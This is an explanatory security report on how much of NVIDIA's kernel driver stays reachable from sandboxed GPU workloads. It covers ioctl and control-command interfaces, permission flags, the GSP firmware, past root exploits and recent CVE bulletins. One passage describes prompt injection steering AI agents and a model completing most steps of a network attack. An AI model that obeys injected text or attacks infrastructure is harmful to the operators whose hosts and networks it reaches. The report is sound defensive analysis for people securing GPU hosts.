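# The NVIDIA kernel driver as the remaining attack surface in sandboxed GPU workloads

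## What stands between a sandboxed program and an NVIDIA GPU?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor with its own memory that works alongside a computer's main processor, the CPU. Much of the world's AI work runs on NVIDIA's GPUs. A program running on the CPU can operate one only through NVIDIA's driver. Part of this driver, the NVIDIA kernel driver, runs inside the operating system's kernel with full control of the machine.

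The NVIDIA driver's attack surface matters more where operators run code they do not trust than on a workstation with one trusted user. Cloud providers rent GPUs to strangers, and companies let AI agents write and run programs. These operators usually put the code in a sandbox, which restricts what it can reach on the host (the machine and kernel that the operator controls). But a GPU program needs the GPU, so the sandbox has to leave some path to the driver open. The remaining protection depends largely on which kernel the driver runs in.

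### User space and kernel space

A CPU runs code at different levels of privilege. Applications run in user space, where each process can access only its own memory and cannot control the hardware directly. The kernel runs in kernel space, where code can read and write all of the machine's memory and change the settings that keep processes apart. An application makes a system call when it needs the kernel to do something, such as open a file. The CPU switches to kernel mode, runs the kernel's code for that call with arguments the application chose, and switches back.

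Linux does not isolate drivers from the rest of the kernel. A driver is typically a kernel module, a file of compiled code that Linux loads into the kernel's memory and runs with the kernel's privileges. If that code miscalculates a length or frees memory too early, an attacker who can trigger the mistake may be able to overwrite kernel data that has nothing to do with the device. An attacker who changes the record of which user a process belongs to, for example, can become the administrator (root), read other users' data, and disable any sandbox that relies on the same kernel for enforcement.

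The *Security Model* of gVisor, an open-source sandbox, describes exploits of bugs behind the system-call interface as the most common kind. It attributes this partly to C, the language of most kernels, which suits hardware work but makes memory errors easy. An attacker typically opens some combination of files or sockets, passes malformed arguments, and races several threads to reach rarely used code. NVIDIA's driver can be attacked the same way. Quarkslab, a French security company, combined two bugs in the driver to go from an unprivileged process to reading and writing kernel memory. NVIDIA fixed both in October 2025.

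### The layers of the GPU software stack

Programs use NVIDIA GPUs for computation mainly through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface. A CUDA call can pass through six layers.

| Layer | What it does | Where it runs | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, such as PyTorch | Turns operations on arrays into CUDA calls | User space | Public |
| CUDA libraries: the runtime and `libcuda.so` | Turn CUDA calls into GPU commands and requests to the kernel | User space | Closed |
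| Device files: `/dev/nvidiactl`, `/dev/nvidia0`, `/dev/nvidia-uvm` | Give programs an entry point to the kernel modules | Boundary between user space and kernel | None of their own |
| Kernel modules: `nvidia.ko`, `nvidia-uvm.ko` | Create GPU objects, manage memory, keep processes apart | Kernel space | Public since 2022, in the open version |
| GSP firmware | Initializes and manages the GPU | A small processor inside the GPU | Closed |
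| The chip | Performs the computation | GPU | Closed design |

NVIDIA uses the word "driver" for two components. The "CUDA driver", `libcuda.so`, is a library that runs inside the application's process and has no special privileges. The device driver runs in the kernel. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) explains that most of CUDA's logic is in the closed-source `libcuda.so`, which handles most requests itself and forwards to the kernel only those that need operating-system privileges, such as memory mapping.

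The closed library, `libcuda.so`, offers no protection, however. An attacker who controls a process also controls every library in it and can bypass `libcuda.so`. Quarkslab sent requests directly to the kernel modules, working from header files that NVIDIA publishes.

Those requests go through the device files. Linux represents many devices as files, and a program that has opened one can issue an ioctl, a system call that sends the driver a device-specific command and a data structure. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the design document for its GPU support, describes which kernel module handles each file. `nvidia.ko` handles `/dev/nvidiactl` and the numbered files, one for each GPU. It passes most commands to its resource manager (RM), the part of the driver that creates and controls GPU objects for programs. `nvidia-uvm.ko`, the module for unified virtual memory (UVM), handles `/dev/nvidia-uvm`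 and manages memory shared between the CPU and GPU. NVIDIA ships three more modules, for displays and for direct transfers between GPUs and other devices, but ordinary CUDA programs don't need them.

Below the kernel modules is the GPU System Processor (GSP), to which NVIDIA has moved much of the driver's work. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, this offloading is the default for all GPUs from the Turing generation (2018) onward. In a commit quoted in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, NVIDIA describes a resource manager split between the host's CPU and the GSP. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, found that the GSP communicates only with the kernel driver, which sends it remote procedure calls (requests to run a function on another processor and return the result). An application therefore cannot communicate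 directly with the GSP, but the driver's requests can carry values that the application supplied.

One path to the GPU bypasses the kernel once it is set up. For speed, `libcuda.so` has the kernel driver map some of the GPU's registers into the application's memory once, at the start. Yan and colleagues describe how the library then writes commands into a buffer, adds a pointer to a queue, and writes to a register known as the doorbell. The GPU then fetches the commands itself. None of these steps involves a system call, so a sandbox that intercepts system calls can control the setup of this channel but not the commands later sent through it. Those commands are confined by the GPU's own memory protection, which the kernel driver configures.

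### One memory allocation, from PyTorch to the chip and back

Suppose a PyTorch program creates an array of about a million 32-bit numbers on the GPU, which takes 4 MB.

PyTorch first searches its own cache of GPU memory, because calls to the driver are slow. If the cache holds no suitable block, PyTorch requests more memory than it needs. For an array of between 1 and 10 MB, it requests 20 MB, according to *A guide to PyTorch's CUDA Caching Allocator* (zdevito, 2022). PyTorch's *CUDA semantics* still lists 20 MB as the default size for these larger blocks. PyTorch makes the request by calling `cudaMalloc`, a CUDA runtime function that relies on `libcuda.so` to carry it out.

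By this point `libcuda.so` has already opened the device files. It issues ioctls on them, each with a data structure that specifies the request. The CPU enters kernel mode, where `nvidia_ioctl()` in `nvidia.ko` receives the command and, in most cases, passes it to the resource manager. The resource manager creates an object to represent the memory and returns a handle, a number the program can use to refer to it later. If a step must run in firmware, the kernel driver sends it to the GSP and collects the result.

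The GPU code also needs an address for the new memory. Code on the GPU uses virtual addresses, which page tables stored in GPU memory translate into physical locations. The kernel driver allocates and fills in these tables (Lin, Yan and colleagues, *GPUBreach*, 2026), and so determines which memory each process can reach. `cudaMalloc` combines physical allocation and mapping in one operation. A single line of Python can exercise both kernel modules, because the UVM module takes part even though the program never requested shared memory. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (2026) reports that the UVM module tracks the block as an "external" range, meaning one for which it does not handle page faults.

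The address then returns through `libcuda.so` and the runtime to PyTorch, which uses 4 MB for the array and keeps the other 16 MB in its cache. If the program creates four more arrays of the same size and uses them in the same queue of GPU work, PyTorch allocates them from the cache without calling the driver. Commands to copy numbers into the array or compute with it go by way of the doorbell.

A well-behaved PyTorch program calls the kernel driver heavily while it starts up and seldom afterwards. This pattern offers little protection, because PyTorch's cache exists for speed, and a hostile program can bypass PyTorch and send the driver any number of strange requests.

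### Direct memory access and the IOMMU

The GPU can also access the host's main memory without going through the CPU. GPUs depend on this direct memory access (DMA) to fetch commands and copy data. A device with unlimited DMA could read or overwrite any page of the host's memory, including the kernel's. The IOMMU, hardware that sits between devices and main memory, prevents this. It checks each access against tables that the host's kernel maintains and blocks access to any page not assigned to the device. However, it cannot check whether the data written to a permitted page is sound. The driver deliberately shares some pages with the GPU, and Lin and colleagues corrupted driver data in such pages to gain root on a machine with its IOMMU switched on.

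### Three places to run untrusted GPU code

An ordinary container is a group of Linux processes with a restricted view of the machine: its own file system, process list and network. It uses the host's kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products for AI-written code on a single server, and the one built on ordinary containers reported the same kernel version as the host, 6.8.0-100-generic. gVisor's developers describe a workload confined in this way as "only one system call away from host compromise". The NVIDIA driver runs in the host's kernel, and an operator gives a container a GPU by making the device files visible inside it. NVIDIA (2026) advertises this arrangement for AI agents in its OpenShell sandbox.

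gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the program and the host. This component, the Sentry, is an ordinary user-space process written in Go, a language that rules out most memory errors, and it handles the program's system calls with its own code. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, programs under gVisor found a kernel calling itself 4.19.0-gvisor. The Sentry has no GPU driver of its own to offer, so a component named nvproxy checks GPU calls and forwards them to the real one. The NVIDIA driver is again in the host's kernel.

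A virtual machine boots its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel, and a hypervisor on the host separates it from the host kernel. One virtual-machine product in the same comparison ran Linux 6.1.158 on the 6.8 host. With passthrough, the operator gives the virtual machine direct control of a whole physical GPU. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes an experimental version for agent sandboxes, in which the host attaches the GPU to VFIO, a Linux facility for assigning devices to virtual machines, instead of to its own NVIDIA driver. The NVIDIA driver runs in the guest kernel.

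### The residual attack surface

An attack surface is all the code that an attacker's input can reach. The residual attack surface is the part that remains reachable once the program is sandboxed. For gVisor without a GPU, that means the Sentry and the short list of host system calls it may make. The developers keep the list short on principle. Under gVisor's rules, the Sentry is not supposed to implement or pass through specialized interfaces such as device-specific ioctls.

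GPU support is an exception to that rule. When a program in the sandbox issues a GPU ioctl that nvproxy supports, the Sentry copies the data structure and reissues the call to the host's driver. This adds any driver code those calls can reach to the remaining attack surface. gVisor's 2023 design document states that isolating GPU workloads from each other, beyond what the driver and hardware already provide, is not a goal.

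Containers and gVisor both put the boundary between the application and the driver. The sandbox restricts or forwards GPU calls, and the host's driver executes them. In a virtual machine with passthrough, the same driver, with the same bugs, runs on the tenant's side of the boundary. A tenant is any customer, user or workload that shares a machine with others who have no reason to trust it. An attacker who exploits one of those bugs takes over the guest's kernel, but still has to get past the hypervisor, the host's device-assignment code and the hardware.

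### Who the attackers are

The most familiar attacker is a cloud customer. Anyone who can pay can rent time on a GPU, choose what to run on it, and test the attack first on a similar card at home. Customers often have root inside their own virtual machine. If several customers share a host, one who takes over its kernel can reach the others' data and models.

An attacker can also deliver hostile code without renting anything, through a model or software package that a company downloads and runs on its own GPUs. Python's pickle format, long a common way to store model weights, allows a file to run code when a program loads it, and a poisoned package can run code when a program imports it. The hostile code then has GPU access because the company has already granted it to the job, which needs it.

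When an AI agent runs code it wrote, the operator may face no human adversary, or one who acts at a distance through prompt injection, planting text in a web page or document that the model then treats as an instruction. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, runs agents under gVisor so that a manipulated agent's shell commands stay inside the sandbox. Agents can also be capable attackers. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute on models up to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which has since been superseded. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps of an attack on a corporate network. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's own study assumes an operator who runs an agent's code on private infrastructure, and it leaves out attacks by one tenant on another, so its results apply only in part to a public cloud.

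All of these attackers start from roughly the same position. They can run ordinary code, including CUDA programs, in a sandbox that has a GPU, but they have no administrator rights on the host. They aim to run code in the host's kernel. This access is valuable even on a single-tenant machine, because the host may hold the operator's passwords and keys and be connected to the rest of the operator's network.

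## How much of the driver can an ordinary program reach?

A program without administrator rights can reach a large part of NVIDIA's kernel driver. People normally run CUDA programs as ordinary users, so the driver has to let those users allocate GPU memory, set up work queues and query the hardware. The size of that part is harder to determine because the driver decides access command by command, and two outside descriptions of the result appear to contradict each other.

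### The object tree

The resource manager represents whatever a program holds on the GPU as an object. Every object has a class, a parent and a handle, so the objects form a tree. NVIDIA (2023) lists the classes in a table in the driver's source, along with the parents that each class may have. In simplified form the tree looks like this:

```
client
└── device
    ├── subdevice
    ├── memory
    └── channel group
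        └── channel
```

The client is the program's session with the driver. A device stands for one GPU or several linked GPUs that work as one, and a subdevice is a single GPU within it. Most memory objects are blocks of memory or ranges of addresses. A channel is a queue of commands for the GPU and can also sit directly under a device.

The tree also helps to keep tenants apart. Each time a program opens `/dev/nvidiactl`, it gets a separate connection to the driver. According to gVisor's design document, the driver by default rejects attempts to use another connection's objects. The kernel module enforces this rule in software, so a mistake in the check could expose one tenant's objects to another.

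### Allocate, control and map

Programs mostly use three operations to work with the tree. To allocate an object, a program passes the driver a class number, the handle of a parent object and usually a data structure with the details. The structure's format depends on the class, and the code that constructs the object interprets it. Every class a program can allocate therefore adds kernel code that reads the program's input.

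A control call sends a command to an object that already exists. Many commands only read information, such as the GPU's name or memory size. Others make changes, such as scheduling a channel so that the GPU starts to process its queue.

Mapping gives the program direct access to the memory behind an object. The program first opens a device file again to get a new connection. It then issues an ioctl on its old connection that specifies the memory and the new connection, and the driver stores these details on the new connection. Finally, the program uses the standard Linux call `mmap` on the new connection to add the memory to its address space. From then on, it can read and write the memory without calling the driver.

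A program can also share its own memory with the driver. It gives the driver an address in its ordinary memory and asks for a memory object backed by the pages there. The driver pins those pages for as long as the object exists, so the kernel can't reclaim them. If the driver unpinned them too early, the GPU could still have access to the pages after the kernel had reassigned them.

Programs can free and duplicate objects too. Open-IOV's *OpenRM*, a wiki page on the resource manager, lists seven top-level interfaces in all, deduced from NVIDIA's source.

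### One ioctl number for every control command

The surface is larger than the count of seven interfaces suggests, because the control operation alone gives access to a long list of commands. An ioctl has three arguments: an open file, a request number and, usually, a pointer to a data structure. In headers from the Linux GVM project, the request number is 0x2B for every allocation, 0x2A for every control call and 0x29 for every free. The specific control command is identified inside the structure. gVisor's developers call the control operation "essentially another level of ioctls".

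Each command number encodes a class, a category and an index. The constants on pkg.go.dev, copied from NVIDIA's headers, include 0x201 (that is, 0x0201), which lists the GPUs attached to a client. The 02 is the category for GPU commands, and the 01 is the index within that category. Commands that begin with 0x2080 belong to the subdevice class.

With this layout, the usual Linux filter for system calls, seccomp-bpf, cannot tell one control command from another, because it can inspect a call's direct arguments but cannot follow a pointer into memory. It can only allow or forbid request 0x2A as a whole. CUDA needs that request, so an operator who wants to run CUDA must allow every control command, from reading the GPU's name to obscure diagnostics. The filter also cannot restrict allocation by class, because the class number is in the structure too.

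A filter has to read the structure to tell commands apart. It also has to pass the driver its own copy, because another thread in the program could otherwise change the command after the check. gVisor's *package nvproxy* therefore keeps four lists: ioctls for `nvidia.ko`, ioctls for the UVM module, control commands and object classes.

### The UVM module's interface

The UVM module is simpler to filter, because each operation has its own ioctl number. Debian's *uvm.go*, whose constants also come from NVIDIA's headers, lists 23 for creating a group of memory ranges, 25 for registering a GPU address space and 27 for registering a channel. NVIDIA reserves the numbers from 200 upward for its tests, and the module rejects those unless an administrator loads it with testing enabled.

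The two modules depend on each other. A program typically allocates memory and channels through the resource manager, then passes them to the UVM module to make them usable in a GPU address space. The UVM module therefore has to handle any kind of object the resource manager lets the program create.

Some of the module's code also runs without an ioctl. CUDA offers "managed" memory that the CPU and GPU can both use, and the UVM module moves its pages back and forth between them. If GPU code touches a page that is in main memory, the GPU raises a page fault and the module moves the page. A tenant can trigger this code by choosing which addresses its GPU program reads. gVisor's developers found that their sandbox cannot intercept these faults, so it has to map `/dev/nvidia-uvm` into the application as a normal system would.

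### Who may issue a command

For control commands, the resource manager has a permission system of its own. In the source file that handles them, NVIDIA (2023) sorts commands by flag:

| Flag on the command | Who may issue it |
|---|---|
| Non-privileged | Any program that has the right object |
| Privileged | Administrators and other kernel code |
| Internal | The driver itself |
| None of these | Kernel code only |

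The last row is a sensible default because if a developer adds a command and forgets the flag, ordinary programs cannot use it. A command can also require particular access rights to the object, which the driver checks separately.

The driver runs some kernel code even for a command it rejects. Before the permission check, it looks up the client, tests whether the size and pointer are consistent, and finds the command's flags. An ordinary program can therefore reach the code that receives every request, although the flags keep it from reaching the code that carries out a restricted command.

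Classes have similar flags. Of 19 entries in the opening part of NVIDIA's class table, 17 allow unprivileged callers to allocate the object and two require administrator rights. The sample is small and omits the channel classes, but it does not suggest an interface built mainly for administrators. Class names can mislead, since `NV01_MEMORY_LOCAL_PRIVILEGED` is one of the 17 that unprivileged callers can allocate.

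### Does most of the interface need administrator rights?

Golem runs a marketplace where people rent out spare computing power, so it has to let strangers' programs use its members' GPUs. In *GPU Security*, a set of notes for the project, Marczykowski-Górecki (2024) called the attack surface open to a GPU user "huge", but added that most of the kernel interface is accessible only to processes with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, the broadest of the separate privileges that make up an administrator's rights on Linux. By contrast, Quarkslab wrote that most of the ioctls on the driver's device files are accessible to unprivileged users.

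Marczykowski-Górecki was probably counting control commands, since the notes point to the directory of headers that defines them, while Quarkslab was describing ioctls. Both statements could be true, because the control ioctl is open to everyone but many of the commands inside it are not.

NVIDIA's source only partly supports the Golem claim. Commands are closed unless a developer opens them, so it is plausible that most are closed. But neither Marczykowski-Górecki nor Quarkslab gives a count, and the default alone does not prove that most are. The notes are also wrong about who can use some commands, because even an administrator's process cannot use those marked internal or left without a flag.

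Even if most commands are closed to ordinary programs, that offers an operator little reassurance, because an attacker needs only one flawed command among the open ones, and NVIDIA cannot close those that CUDA depends on. The flags support one of Marczykowski-Górecki's recommendations, that a workload never have `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. A container started in Docker's "privileged" mode has that capability, so it can also issue the commands reserved for administrators.

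### Measures of size

The source package for version 555.58.02 of the driver contains about 1.17 million lines, according to automated counts on Debian's page for the driver file *nv.c*. That total includes display code, which a CUDA program does not use, and code that NVIDIA generates by script, so it is a poor measure of how much an ordinary program can reach.

gVisor's developers approached the question from the other side, by recording what a program uses. They ran a minimal CUDA workload on one virtual machine and logged its calls. It issued 14 kinds of ioctl to `nvidia.ko` and 10 to the UVM module, and allocated objects of 13 classes. It also used 55 control commands, nine of which the developers could not find in the published source. They guessed that these were specific to the proprietary version of the driver, or "just well-hidden".

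More varied programs need access to more of the driver. In *nvproxy*, a change proposed to gVisor in April 2026, ibondarenko1 counted 183 control commands that gVisor recognizes and checks individually.

| Measure | Count | Date or version | How counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of C | 1,149,014 | 555.58.02 (2024) | Debian's automated count of the whole source package |
| Lines of C++ | 23,369 | 555.58.02 (2024) | Same count |
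| Kinds of ioctl in a minimal CUDA run | 24 | June 2023 | gVisor's log, both modules together |
| Control commands in the same run | 55 | June 2023 | Same log, including nine without known names |
| Control commands that gVisor checks | 183 | April 2026 | ibondarenko1's count of gVisor's handlers |
| Classes open to unprivileged callers | 17 of 19 | 2023 source | Entries from the opening part of NVIDIA's class table |

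The 183 commands are only those that gVisor's developers chose to support, so the driver has more in total. Finding the exact share open to ordinary programs would require checking the flags on every command in a particular driver version, and the result could change with the next release because NVIDIA does not promise a stable interface.

Edera, which sells a product for isolating the driver, is less careful with its numbers. Its article *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* mentions "hundreds of ioctl commands" without giving a count. That is plausible for control commands but not for the ioctl numbers that a system-call filter checks. The article also calls all the kernel modules closed-source, although NVIDIA has published an open version and, according to its current documentation, supports Blackwell and later GPUs only with that version.

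### From the kernel module to the GSP firmware

A tenant's request can reach code that is not in the published source, because the kernel module passes part of the work to the GSP. The module keeps the tasks that involve Linux itself: checking permissions, tracking handles, pinning pages and mapping memory into processes. In the Linux kernel commit *Merge tag 'topic/nvidia-gsp-2023-11-03'*, Torvalds (2023) quotes a developer as saying that the GSP's firmware takes over nearly all of the GPU's initialization and power management.

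NVIDIA marks some control commands with another flag, "route to physical", which makes the kernel module forward them to the GSP firmware on GPUs that use it. Some classes have a similar flag, so creating an object of that class in the kernel module also creates one in the firmware. When every GPU in a machine uses the firmware, the kernel module locks only the GPU concerned when it handles a routed command, and it lets several such commands hold the main lock at once. This is faster but makes race conditions more likely.

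The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* describes how the messages travel through two queues, one for commands and one for status. The messages closely resemble the requests that programs make. A patch for a new open-source driver, posted to the Linux kernel mailing list in August 2025, lists message types for allocating objects and memory, mapping memory, freeing objects and issuing control commands.

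When a tenant's program issues a routed control command, the kernel module copies the program's data structure, checks the permission flag and the object, and places a message in the command queue. The firmware reads the message, including any values the tenant chose, carries out the command, and replies through the status queue. The kernel module then copies the reply back to the program.

For some commands, software outside NVIDIA cannot check those values. According to ibondarenko1, gVisor forwarded two undocumented groups of commands, with up to 1 MB of data from the sandbox, without examining the contents. A single bit in the command number identifies one group. The other belongs to a class named `NV2081_BINAPI`, which NVIDIA's table lists as open to unprivileged callers and as also created in the firmware. A gVisor maintainer agreed with the proposal to block both groups, but noted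 that CUDA's libraries still used the second in driver version 525. The maintainer added that gVisor could not check the contents instead, because NVIDIA has not documented them.

The sizes of the compiled files give a rough idea of how much code is missing from the open module. The blog threedots.ovh lists 44 MB for the core of the proprietary module and 6.3 MB for the open one. The difference is larger than the amount of code NVIDIA moved to the GSP, because the proprietary file also contains firmware for other processors on the GPU.

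An ordinary program can reach those other processors too. Marczykowski-Górecki lists firmware for switching between programs, encoding and decoding video, decoding JPEG images and estimating motion between frames, all of which handles commands from users. Much of this work arrives through the doorbell, not through ioctls.

### Comparison with Linux system calls

Linux has somewhat more than 350 system calls on x86-64 processors. gVisor supports 183 NVIDIA control commands, about half that number, and all of them go through a single system call, `ioctl`. A sandbox that limits a program to a few dozen system calls but leaves the NVIDIA driver open therefore removes much less attack surface than the number of blocked calls suggests.

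Comparing the two counts doesn't show which interface is more dangerous. A command that returns the GPU's name and a call that starts a new process each count as one, though starting a process runs far more code. Several Linux system calls also accept large sets of commands, so 350 understates the size of the system call interface. Neither number reflects how many people have searched the code for bugs.

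Counting commands one at a time also misses what they can do in combination. The resource manager lets a program allocate a memory object that belongs to no GPU. Quarkslab crashed the kernel by allocating one and then trying to map it through the UVM module, whose mapping code didn't handle memory objects without a GPU.

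## What does the driver's record of vulnerabilities show?

The bug behind Quarkslab's crash is part of a public record that goes back about twenty years. Each publicly known flaw normally gets a CVE, a numbered entry in a shared catalog. NVIDIA groups its CVEs into security bulletins that list the driver versions containing the fixes. The record includes many bugs that an ordinary Linux user could reach, but it is a poor guide to how many bugs remain in the driver.

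### Root exploits in 2006 and 2012

In October 2006 the security company Rapid7 published a working exploit that gave an attacker root through NVIDIA's Linux driver (CVE-2006-5379). The bug was in code that draws text. A character with a very large width made the driver write outside the memory it had set aside, and Rapid7 warned that a malicious web page could trigger this. The code ran in the X server, the program that draws the Linux desktop, which ran as root at the time, so the attacker didn't need a bug in the kernel module. Containers that run CUDA programs rarely include an X server, so the 2006 flaw is mostly irrelevant to cloud GPUs.

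An exploit from August 2012 (CVE-2012-4225) is much closer to the current problem. Dave Airlie, a Linux graphics developer, published it for an anonymous author who had told NVIDIA about the flaw more than a month earlier and received no reply. The exploit needed only permission to open `/dev/nvidia0`. It used that file to access the GPU's registers, then used the registers to point the VGA window, a small range of addresses normally used to reach video memory, at the kernel's memory. It then searched for the kernel's record of the exploit's user identity and changed it to root.

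NVIDIA released fixed drivers within days. It had fixed a similar flaw that April (CVE-2012-0946), which also let anyone with access to the device files reach memory they should not have. Operators now give every container that needs a GPU access to the same device files.

### The bulletins of 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA now publishes driver flaws every few months. The table separates Linux from Windows as far as published descriptions allow.

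| Bulletin | Total flaws | In the display driver | In vGPU software |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | At least 7 | 7, not separated by system | Not counted |
| October 2025 | At least 6 | 4 Linux, 1 both systems | 1 |
| January 2026 | 5 | 1 Linux, 2 Windows | At most 2 |
| May 2026 | 14 or 15 | At least 2 Linux, 2 both systems, 1 Windows | At least 1 |
| 30 September 2026 | 114 | 98, not separated by system | 16 |

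"Display driver" is NVIDIA's name for the whole driver package, including the parts that CUDA uses. The vGPU software divides one GPU among several virtual machines.

The July figure comes from Dell's *DSA-2025-241* (2025), an advisory for its own PCs, so NVIDIA's total may be higher. NVIDIA's October *Security Bulletin* (2025) describes four flaws in the Linux driver, one in a video decoder on both systems, and one in the Virtual GPU Manager, the part of the vGPU software that runs on the host.

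GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA security bulletin for January 2026 reveals new GPU driver security issues* (2026) lists one flaw affecting desktop Linux, CVE-2025-33219, and two affecting Windows. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) links five CVE numbers to the same bulletin, which leaves two for other software.

For May, Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) lists 15 flaws, while TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports 14. The table's May entries cover only six of these flaws, all with descriptions that identify the affected system or component.

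Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists 63 of September's 98 display driver flaws as high severity and 35 as medium. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) lists one critical, 76 high and 37 medium flaws for the whole bulletin. By subtraction, the 16 vGPU flaws consist of the critical one (CVE-2026-47574), 13 high and two medium.

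NVIDIA published another bulletin on 24 November, but the ten flaws it covers do not add to the display driver's count. According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026), they affect the Jetson and IGX product lines, which NVIDIA sells for robots and industrial equipment.

The vulnerabilities in these bulletins can affect workstation and data-center cards, although news coverage often presents them as a matter for gamers. TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms eight high-risk vulnerabilities in GeForce drivers, urges everyone updates*, about an earlier bulletin, names NVIDIA's gaming brand in its headline but notes that professional and workstation cards were affected too. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-24198*, lists the same two fixed Linux versions, 595.71.05 and 580.159.03, for workstation cards and for Tesla, NVIDIA's data-center line.

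### Recurring kinds of bug

Most of the published flaws are memory errors of the kind that C makes easy.

| CVE | System | Kind of bug |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-33218 | Windows | Integer overflow |
| CVE-2025-33219 | Linux | Integer overflow |
| CVE-2026-24187 | Linux | Use-after-free |
| CVE-2026-24190 | Both | Improper access to GPU resources |
| CVE-2026-24191 | Windows | Value changes between check and use |
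| CVE-2026-24193 | Both | Out-of-bounds write |
| CVE-2026-24198 | Linux | Race condition |
| CVE-2026-24201 | Virtual GPU Manager | Out-of-bounds write |

An integer overflow happens when a calculation produces a number too large for the space that holds it. Suppose a program asks a driver to store 1,073,741,825 entries of 4 bytes each. They need 4,294,967,300 bytes, but a 32-bit number returns to zero after 4,294,967,295, so a driver that stores the size in 32 bits calculates 4 bytes. If it reserves 4 bytes and then copies in all the entries, it overwrites the kernel memory that follows. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33219* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, places January's Linux overflow in the NVIDIA kernel module but does not identify the calculation that went wrong.

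That example ends in an out-of-bounds write, which can also come from a missing or incorrect length check. Out-of-bounds reads are usually less serious, but they can reveal another program's data or the location of kernel objects an attacker needs to find.

In a use-after-free, the driver releases a block of memory but keeps a pointer to it. An attacker tries to make the kernel reuse the block for something else before the driver follows the old pointer. If this works, the driver treats the new contents as the old object. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* describes such a bug in the Linux driver. The resource manager's design creates many opportunities for such mistakes, because programs can create, duplicate, share and free its objects in almost any order.

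Race conditions, in which two threads call the driver at once and the result depends on which gets there first, often lead to the same kind of damage. One of the October 2025 Linux flaws combined a race with a double free, in which the driver releases the same block of memory twice. The Windows flaw in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24191* (2026) is a time-of-check to time-of-use bug, in which an attacker changes a value after the driver checks it but before the driver uses it. gVisor's nvproxy guards against one form of this on Linux by passing the driver a separate copy of the data.

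Three of the six October flaws were null pointer dereferences, where the driver tries to use an object that doesn't exist. NVIDIA expected these to cause only denial of service, usually a crash. One of them, which a user could trigger "by allocating a specific memory resource", matches Quarkslab's crash. On a shared host, a crash can stop every tenant's work.

CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24190* (2026), an entry in a database run by Luxembourg's computer emergency center, describes improper access to GPU resources through the driver's kernel-mode layer on Windows and Linux. This kind of flaw can occur without memory corruption, so rewriting the driver in a memory-safe language would not necessarily prevent it.

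September's 98 flaws cover nearly all of these types. Security NEXT lists out-of-bounds reads and writes, use-after-free, integer overflows, null pointers, faulty access control, and type confusion, in which the driver mistakes one kind of object for another. It places them in the kernel-mode layers for Windows and Linux and in firmware.

### Why was the September 2026 bulletin so large?

Neither Security NEXT nor HardverFokusz.hu gives a reason for the jump or credits an AI system with finding any of the 114 flaws. AI is still an obvious possible explanation, because models can now read large amounts of code and test suspected bugs, and NVIDIA publishes much of the Linux driver's source.

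Other software makers also published long lists of security fixes that autumn. Security NEXT's headlines from around that time include 108 fixes in Chrome 154 and 76 in Firefox 157. These numbers are consistent with a general improvement in finding bugs, through AI or otherwise, but they are weak evidence of it because large browser updates are not new.

NVIDIA could also have run a special audit, saved up fixes for one release, or started assigning CVEs to bugs it used to fix without an announcement. If NVIDIA cleared a backlog, operators might see short bulletins next. If the cause is a way of finding bugs that takes less effort, attackers can use it too, and more long bulletins are likely.

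### How CVE-2026-24187 got a score of 8.8

NVIDIA rates severity with CVSS, a scale of 0 to 10 that is less precise than it looks, because a single judgment about security boundaries can change a driver flaw's score by a full point.

Version 3.1 of the scale combines eight ratings. Four describe how hard the attack is: whether the attacker needs local access, how complicated the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether a victim has to do something. Three describe the possible harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, called scope, records whether an exploit can affect things outside the security authority of the component that contains the bug.

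CVE-2026-24190 has a score of 7.8. As CVELogic's *CVE-2026-24190* explains, the attack is straightforward, an ordinary user account is enough, nobody else has to take part, and all three kinds of harm are high. Its scope is unchanged. With local access as the remaining rating, the calculation is:

- Impact: 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87
- Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.83
- Score: 5.87 + 1.83 = 7.71 before rounding the parts, which CVSS rounds up to 7.8

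The 0.44 is 1 minus 0.56, the value for high harm. The factors after 8.22 stand for local access, low complexity, low privileges and no action by the victim.

If the scope is changed, CVSS uses a different formula for impact, gives more weight to low-privilege attacks and multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08. Impact becomes 6.05 and exploitability 2.01, so the result is just over 8.70, which CVSS rounds up to 8.8. TechRadar reports this score for CVE-2026-24187.

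A local flaw with unchanged scope cannot score above 8.4, even if the attacker needs no privileges. Cybersecurity Help lists local access as the route of attack for the May bulletin, so the 8.8 must mean that NVIDIA rated the scope as changed. If the damage were judged to stay within the operating system and every other rating were the same, the score would be 7.8.

Both views are defensible. Bugs that give an ordinary user control of the kernel usually count as unchanged scope, because the kernel was already responsible for that user's access. A bug that lets a tenant escape a container or virtual machine crosses a boundary that someone else relies on. The record for CVE-2026-24187 in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists versions of the Virtual GPU Manager as affected. That might explain NVIDIA's choice, but the short description of the flaw does not mention scope.

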